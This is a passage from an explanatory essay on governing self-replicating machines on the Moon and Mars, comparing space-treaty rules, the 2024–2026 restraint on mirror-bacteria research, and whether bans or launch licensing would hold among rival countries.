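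A sterile replicator would satisfy all the limits on microbes, however many copies it made. On the Moon, its owners would mainly have to file documents, even if the copies eventually covered a third of the surface. Billions of unwanted machines could count as contamination in the ordinary sense of the word, but governments have applied the term mostly to microbes and organic chemicals. The Outer Space Treaty requires a country to consult others if its project might seriously interfere with theirs. It also forbids claiming territory by occupying it, which a growing field of factories might come close to doing.

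The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies more clearly to a replicator. It covers the Moon and the other planets and moons of the solar system, and requires its members to prevent "the disruption of the existing balance" of their environments, by contamination or otherwise. But fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

### The warning against mirror bacteria

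In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They urged that nobody create such organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerged that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes the passage. This recommendation is stricter than Asilomar and the Foresight Guidelines, which would both let work continue with enough safeguards.

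The stricter position is easier to justify for mirror bacteria than it would be for factories. Somebody could deliberately remove a dependence built into the bacteria. The WHO thinks that if they then spread, it would probably be impossible to protect every species they might infect. People would also give up little by not making them, because chemists can already make useful mirror-image molecules without mirror cells. *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says mirror life has no practical benefit.

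Other bodies largely agreed over the next two years. In June 2025, nearly a hundred experts attended workshops at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders said they wouldn't pay for attempts to create them, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects that people might misuse. A UNESCO committee called for a moratorium, but none followed at once, which disappointed some people. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, that asked for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible and suggested a global forum to agree on "red lines".

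It is hard to decide where to draw those lines. UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, recommends a clear distinction between single mirror molecules and anything that can replicate. This distinction is good for safety, because a molecule that can't copy itself can't start an epidemic. But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports a later warning from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund that research on other subjects could make it easier to create a mirror organism. Some scientists therefore want to stop at an earlier step. A programme to develop a Mars seed would face the same question, because printing a motor and smelting iron are both harmless, but each brings a complete replicator closer.

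The first strong national measure came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms" and for several kinds of research that make germs more dangerous. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report relevant privately funded work. But the policy doesn't ban privately funded research, because according to the policy a ban would need further legislation, and it generally allows work done purely on computers.

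CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It also quoted an officer of the American Society for Microbiology who would rather pay for safer facilities and training than prohibit research on disease. He was objecting to the policy as a whole and didn't mention mirror life. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reported that as of September no government had passed a law against creating mirror organisms, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

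So far the restraint seems to be working. Ireland knows of no group trying to make a mirror organism, although governments funded such projects as recently as 2019. But experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years, so no laboratory close to succeeding has yet tested the agreement.

### Would rivals comply?

Voluntary restraint is quick to arrange and needs no new law. It held for recombinant DNA research in 1974 because few people could do the experiments, they knew each other, and they expected to resume soon. Companies and countries racing to industrialise the Moon would have much more to lose by waiting. If two countries' machines both double every year, the country that lands its first machines two years earlier will have four times as much machinery as long as both keep doubling.

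Jacobstein makes the usual objection that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. He also points out that countries violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a massive scale from the start. The Soviet Union, for example, helped bring the convention into force in 1975 but kept a huge secret weapons programme. Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better, partly because, as Joy noted, the weapons need rare materials.

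The objection matters more if many groups could build the machine. If 10,000 groups could, and each had a 0.01 per cent chance of breaking the ban, about one would break it on average. With only ten such groups, the chance that any would break it is about one in a thousand. Many groups could eventually be able to build microscopic replicators. For now, though, few organisations can land a 100-tonne seed on the Moon, and nobody can hide the launch. The Outer Space Treaty also lets countries inspect each other's installations on the Moon and planets if they give notice and allow visits in return.

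Manufacturers would lose little from a ban on free-living microscopic replicators. But a ban on all replicators would also prevent the Mars projects people want, giving governments a stronger reason to break it or never agree to it. Licensing suits those projects better. American authorities already review a commercial rocket's payload before licensing its launch, and they could ask for evidence about a seed's copy limit and what it needs from Earth.

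A licence gives a government most of its influence before the launch. Withdrawing it afterwards does nothing unless the owners can still stop the machines. But if each copy needs a part from Earth, every delivery needs its own launch licence, and the government can check how the machines are behaving before approving the next one. This works only if other countries don't supply the parts. If the seed needed nothing from Earth, the government would decide only once, based on tests of a machine that had never worked on Mars.

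Licensing also fails if a country will license almost anything. Companies could move there, much as shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules. Other governments could refuse to sell that country rockets or parts, but the treaty has no enforcement body, and a country can withdraw on one year's notice.
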